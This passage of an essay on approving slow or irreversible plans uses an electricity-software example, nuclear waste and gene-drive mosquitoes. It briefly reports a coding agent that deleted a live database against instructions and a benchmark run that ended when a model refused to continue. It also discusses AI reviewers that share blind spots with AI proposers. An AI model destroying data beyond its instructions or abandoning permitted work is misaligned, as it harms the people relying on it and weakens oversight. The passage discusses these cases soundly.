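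The researchers also ran a separate 50-day test. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that only GPT-5.5 made a profit in the first version of the results. In the revised version from July 2026, no model did. The test can't show how the 500-day runs were doing on day 50, because the researchers told the agents about the shorter horizon. An agent that knows it has 50 days has no reason to pay for research that will bring in money on day 200. The poor results therefore suggest that the agents were also weak at short-term planning, and that their difficulties over 500 days weren't due only to the task's length.

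The exact amounts deserve little weight. The Decoder gives $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5's best run in the earlier results, nearly four times the revised figure. It also notes that one of the model's three runs ended when it refused to continue, and that a different model handled some of the requests in the other two. In the revised results, three models finished their best run with more money than they started with, and none beat the fixed rules. Newer models may do better, but the underlying problem seems more likely to last than these results. The costs come first, and a review based on cash comes too early.

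### Telling slowness from risk

An overseer can reasonably object to a slow plan because, if the plan turns out to be bad, it can do harm for longer before anyone notices. If a hidden fault in the electricity software costs customers 2 million a year, finding it after five years instead of one adds 8 million to the damage. The overseer can estimate this risk and compare it with the plan's benefits.

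Some refusals have no such estimate behind them. These are signs that an overseer may be rejecting a plan because it is slow:

- The overseer would approve the plan if its results came in one year instead of five, even with the same chance of failure, the same recovery cost and the same total harm if it failed.
- Reviewers complain that there are no early results, but can't name a loss that they expect.
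- Nobody has estimated what it would cost to refuse the plan, or checked how long the opportunity will last.
- The plan is losing about as much as the proposer predicted for this point, no new evidence has appeared, and the overseer wants to stop it anyway.
- Among past proposals with similar recovery costs and expected benefits, the overseer approved far more of the quick ones.
- Proposers used to submit long-term plans and no longer do.

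Spotting the last two signs requires records of refused proposals, which many organisations don't keep. An overseer could start by writing down the main reason for each refusal and checking a few years later what happened to the idea, especially if someone else carried it out.

It also helps to ask what change to the plan would answer the objection. If the overseer of the electricity plan objects that going back in year five would cost 31 million, the operator could extend the support contract or keep more engineers trained on the old software. Neither change would satisfy an overseer whose only objection is that five years is a long time to wait.

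## Terms for approving a plan that cannot be undone

Some plans stay irreversible however much the proposer changes them. An overseer could refuse every such plan, or count irreversibility as a drawback and approve the plans whose benefits outweigh it.

A fixed requirement that plans be reversible is harder to argue around than a weighing of downsides. The overseer only has to decide whether someone can undo the plan, so a proposer gains nothing by exaggerating its benefits. Weighing the downsides takes several estimates, most of which may come from the proposer. But the fixed requirement excludes valuable commitments, such as research with unrecoverable early spending. It is also harder to apply than it looks, because people disagree about what counts as undoing something.

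A limit on the recovery cost is a compromise between the two. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), a paper on automated planning, examines whether an agent can get back from each possible outcome of an action at a cost of at most k. The planner can rule out some actions without computing the true cost. It estimates the cost of returning in a simplified model where no step costs more than it would in reality. If the estimate exceeds k for any outcome, the true cost does too, so the action fails the test.

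An overseer can use a proposer's estimates in the same way, since they tend to be too low. Suppose the limit for the electricity plan is 25 million. If the supplier expects a return in year five to cost 28 million, the plan fails, but an estimate of 20 million doesn't show that it passes.

### Sunk money and harm to others

An overseer can also set a fixed limit for some losses and weigh the rest. In the worked example with nothing recoverable, committing to the electricity plan at once was worth 32, and staging it with an 80% accurate signal was worth 35.2. Suppose the operator can recover half of everything it has spent if the plan fails or the overseer stops it. Committing now fails 40% of the time and would then recover 50, so it is worth

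32 + 0.4 × 50 = 52

With staging, the overseer stops after the first stage 44% of the time, which recovers 10, and carries a bad plan through 8% of the time, which recovers 55. Staging is therefore worth

35.2 + 0.44 × 10 + 0.08 × 55 = 44

Now suppose that a bad plan also does harm H to people outside the operator if the operator carries it through, for instance by causing blackouts, and that nothing recovers this harm. The trial in one district does no such harm. The values become

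52 − 0.4H for committing now, and 44 − 0.08H for staging

| Share of outlay recovered | Outside harm from a bad plan | Commit now | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 | 35.2 |
| Half | 0 | 52 | 44 |
| Half | 25 | 42 | 42 |
| Half | 100 | 12 | 36 |

In the second row, the gate has no value because an overseer who ignored the signal and always continued would also get 44, so staging only adds expense. Staging overtakes committing now at a harm of 25. At a harm of 100, it is worth three times as much, and it would still be better if the overseer stopped after only 30% of bad results. Without recovery or outside harm, the overseer had to stop after more than 76% of bad results for staging to be better.

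Recovering half the outlay moves the comparison by 11.2 in favour of committing now, and the harm of 100 moves it by 32 in favour of staging. These numbers are invented, but harm to other people is generally more worrying than sunk money. The operator can't lose more money on the plan than it spends, while the harm to other people has no such limit, and they didn't agree to take the risk.

### Where expected values mislead

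*Metis AI* (2026), a paper about digital tasks that resist automation, argues that optimisation is the wrong approach when an error could do unbounded harm and nobody could recover from it. It also argues that expected-value calculations favour irreversible action because they treat a decision as a single event. The second criticism applies only to calculations that leave out later decisions. The expected values for staging, for example, include the chance to stop.

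The first criticism is stronger. Suppose a bad electricity plan has a very small chance of causing a catastrophe, which the overseer counts as a harm of one million. If half the outlay can be recovered, the best decision depends on exactly how small that chance is.

| Chance of catastrophe if the operator carries out a bad plan | Commit now | Stage | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 48 | 43.2 | Commit now |
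| 1 in 10,000 | 12 | 36 | Stage |
| 1 in 1,000 | −348 | −36 | Refuse |

No operator has enough experience to tell these three chances apart. The figure of one million is also arbitrary, and doubling it would have the same effect as doubling the chance. The result comes almost entirely from these two guesses, so it is less precise than it looks.

*Metis AI* cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 for giving disproportionate weight to catastrophic outcomes when consequences are irreversible. This is reasonable if only one choice could end in catastrophe, but less helpful if refusing the plan could also end in one, for example because the old control software is about to fail.

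For harm of this kind, setting a fixed limit seems better than weighing the harm against the plan's benefits. The overseer can state the limit in physical terms before seeing those benefits, for example, that no single software fault may cut power to a hospital for longer than its generators can run. Engineers can check whether the design meets this limit without estimating how often faults will occur. The overseer can then weigh money, delay and inconvenience as usual.

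### Four other things to check

Reversibility is only one of the properties that should affect an approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for deciding how much an AI system may do alone when it writes, defends or tests software. The table applies them to the main contract for the electricity plan.

| Criterion | What it measures | Main contract |
|---|---|---|
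| Consequence | How severe the harm is if the action is wrong | High, because a fault could black out a city |
| Reversibility | Whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action | Low, and falling each year |
| Time-criticality | Whether the decision must come faster than a competent person can review it | Low, because the overseer has weeks |
| Verifiability | Whether a check exists that is independent of the AI system | Low until the network has been through storms |
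| Adversarial exposure | Whether an adversary can shape the information behind the action | High if attackers could alter the network data |

Ghanem calls reversibility "the single most important criterion" because an error that can be undone is only a setback. He cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. The platform recovered the data from a saved copy.

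His own rules give reversibility a smaller role. An AI system may act without supervision only if the action is easy to undo, does little harm, has a good independent check and has little exposure to adversaries. If there is no time for a person to review an action, the system may take it under supervision when it is either reversible or easy to verify, so a good check can replace reversibility. Ghanem's description of this level of autonomy doesn't match the rule, because it allows only reversible actions. If there is no good check, and either the consequences or the exposure is high, the system may only advise and a person must decide. The electricity contract falls under this last rule, and would even if the operator could cancel it the next day.

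Reversibility also depends on some of the other criteria. For example, people won't undo an error they can't detect. An operator might restore a hospital's power within an hour, but patients could have died by then. Conversely, an agent can't take back a thank-you message to a customer, but the message doesn't need review. Waghmare and Sufi intend their reversibility classes only to complement limits on severity and authority, which seems right. An overseer should first ask how bad the harm could be, then use reversibility to decide how much confidence the approval requires.

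Ghanem's scheme is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. He also says physical systems, where reversal is often impossible, would need separate treatment. So an electricity overseer can use the scheme's questions but shouldn't rely on its rules.

### Terms that limit the damage

An overseer who approves an irreversible plan can still set terms that make a mistake less likely or less harmful. Finland set several such terms for Onkalo, a repository for used nuclear fuel more than 400 metres underground. In October 2026 the government granted an operating licence to Posiva, which built the repository, according to dpa-AFX's *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager* (2026).

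Someone outside the project should review the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Finland's nuclear regulator reports in STUK's *Säteilyturvakeskus puoltaa käyttölupaa käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoituslaitokselle* (2026) that its staff and outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing the project since 2000. Few overseers can afford anything similar, but they can test whether a reviewer is independent. Ghanem suggests comparing two rates:

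coincident-failure ratio = share of the proposer's own flaws that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted flaws that the reviewer misses

If an AI reviewer misses 10% of planted flaws but 30% of the flaws in plans by a particular AI proposer, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. The reviewer and proposer probably share a blind spot, and adding a second reviewer of the same kind wouldn't help much. A reviewer from a different company won't necessarily have a lower ratio, because companies often train their models on the same public data.

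The overseer can also ask for a design change that shrinks the part of the plan that can't be undone, which can sometimes replace a gate. Suppose the electricity operator could divide its network so that a fault in one part can't spread to the others, reducing the outside harm from 100 to 25. Committing now would then be worth as much as staging, apart from the cost of dividing the network.

A trial should happen somewhere that a failure can't spread. Posiva began a trial run of its repository without any used fuel. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end* reported that the run would take several months. STUK said supervising these tests was one of the time-consuming parts of its review, and it was then still waiting for most of the reports on safety-related systems. The electricity operator could run its trial in a district that engineers can disconnect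 from the rest of the network. In either case, the overseer has to wait for the results.

The proposer should set aside money for repairs before the work begins, because it may be unable to pay if the plan fails. Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review* reports that Posiva has joined a national system that provides for the costs of managing nuclear waste. For the electricity plan, the overseer could require insurance against the outside harm of 100. An insurer who agreed with the overseer's figures would charge at least 40 to cover an immediate commitment and 8 to cover the staged plan. A much higher quote would be a warning from someone with money at stake. But neither insurance nor a reserve can restore a life, so this term can't replace the fixed limit.

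Approval should also expire. Onkalo's licence runs until 2070, and Posiva must submit a safety assessment every ten years, according to Antena 3's *Deșeuri nucleare îngropate la peste 400 m adâncime*. STUK must also make a separate decision before disposal can start. If the licence expires, the waste already underground will stay, but Posiva won't be able to add more. An expiry date therefore helps only if the operator does the irreversible work in stages.

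Finally, the overseer should record what would have changed the decision. With half the outlay recoverable and an outside harm of 100, the record for the electricity plan might state that the overseer chose staging, and would have

- committed at once if the estimated harm had been below 25
- refused if the estimated harm had been above 550
- refused if the chance of a good plan had been below about 31%.

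Each figure assumes that the other estimates stay the same. If a later study estimates the harm at 600, anyone can see that the grounds for approval no longer hold, even if the people who approved the plan have left.

### Releasing mosquitoes that nobody can recall

Researchers have designed an approval process for gene-drive mosquitoes that includes many of these terms. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to almost all of an insect's offspring. Releasing a small number of these mosquitoes could spread the change through a wild population and reduce malaria, either by shrinking the population or by making the mosquitoes less able to transmit the parasite. The change would keep spreading after the releases stopped, and people might be unable to remove it if it did harm.

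A requirement that every plan be reversible would rule out gene drive mosquitoes designed to persist in the wild, although their persistence also makes them promising. In *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, James, Collins and colleagues (2018) found no modelling suggesting that a version designed to die out could reduce malaria appreciably across sub-Saharan Africa. They recommend that overseers also consider the risks of leaving things as they are.

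The World Health Organization's guidance for genetically modified mosquitoes has four phases: laboratory tests, small field trials with some isolation, larger open trials, and monitored public use. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024) points out that the later phases are hard to separate for a gene drive, because it can spread beyond the trial site without anyone approving the next phase. James and colleagues therefore treat the end of laboratory testing as a major decision point. This places the decision before a step that may be irreversible, but it has to be made without any evidence from the field.

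Under their recommendations, developers first define how safe and effective the mosquitoes must be, and can proceed only if the mosquitoes meet those criteria. Independent experts assess the project's risks and publish the results. The assessment must be updated before each expansion, and national regulators still conduct their own. The first release should be small and as isolated as is practical. Tanzanian researchers have identified Ukerewe Island as a suitable pilot site, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria*. Funders must commit enough money to meet their long-term obligations to the researchers and host countries, and developers need a plan for dealing with harm.

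Developers can also start with a closely related mosquito that lacks the drive, so the genetic change becomes rarer with each generation. This gives staff and regulators experience at lower risk, but it can't show everything a persistent change would do. The extra trial could also delay a useful product while people continue to die of malaria. James and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether the information is worth the delay.

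Connolly and colleagues discuss whether the first gene drive trials should measure only how well the drive spreads, or also whether it reduces malaria. Spread comes first and is easier to measure, but it doesn't prove that fewer people will become ill. And once a trial has shown that the drive spreads well, the drive is already harder to remove. An overseer of any irreversible plan should check whether collecting the early evidence would make it too late to stop.

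No gene drive has yet gone through the whole process. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* reports that no one has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, and that the research project Target Malaria hopes to run field trials by 2030. Burkina Faso suspended the project's work in August 2025 and later ended it, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. Target Malaria responded that it had followed national law. The government could still prevent a gene-drive release because none had taken place. Liability for harm and ways to stop a release are still under debate. Because the mosquitoes could cross borders, one country's approval might commit its neighbours.

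### The whole decision, applied to the electricity plan

1. The overseer asks when anyone will be able to check the plan. Evidence will arrive within five years, so staging may help.
2. The overseer fills in one estimating sheet for approval and another for refusal, since either choice could be hard to reverse by year five.
3. Independent engineers look for harm that nobody could repair. If the design breaks the limit on hospital power cuts, the operator has to change it before the overseer considers the benefits.
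4. The overseer compares committing, staging, waiting and refusing, using a range of estimates. With an outside harm of 100 and no other operator to learn from, the overseer chooses staging.
5. The overseer approves work in one district that engineers can disconnect from the network. Before it starts, the overseer sets the conditions for stopping and names the person who will decide.
6. After several months of normal use, the operator's engineers switch the district back with the proposer's system disconnected. If they can't, the plan goes no further until they can.
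7. At the gate, a bad result ends the plan. After a good result, the overseer considers the main contract as an irreversible commitment, with an independent review and money for repairs.
8. The operator then converts the other districts in small groups. Approval for each group expires unless the engineers can still restore the old software everywhere within the agreed time.
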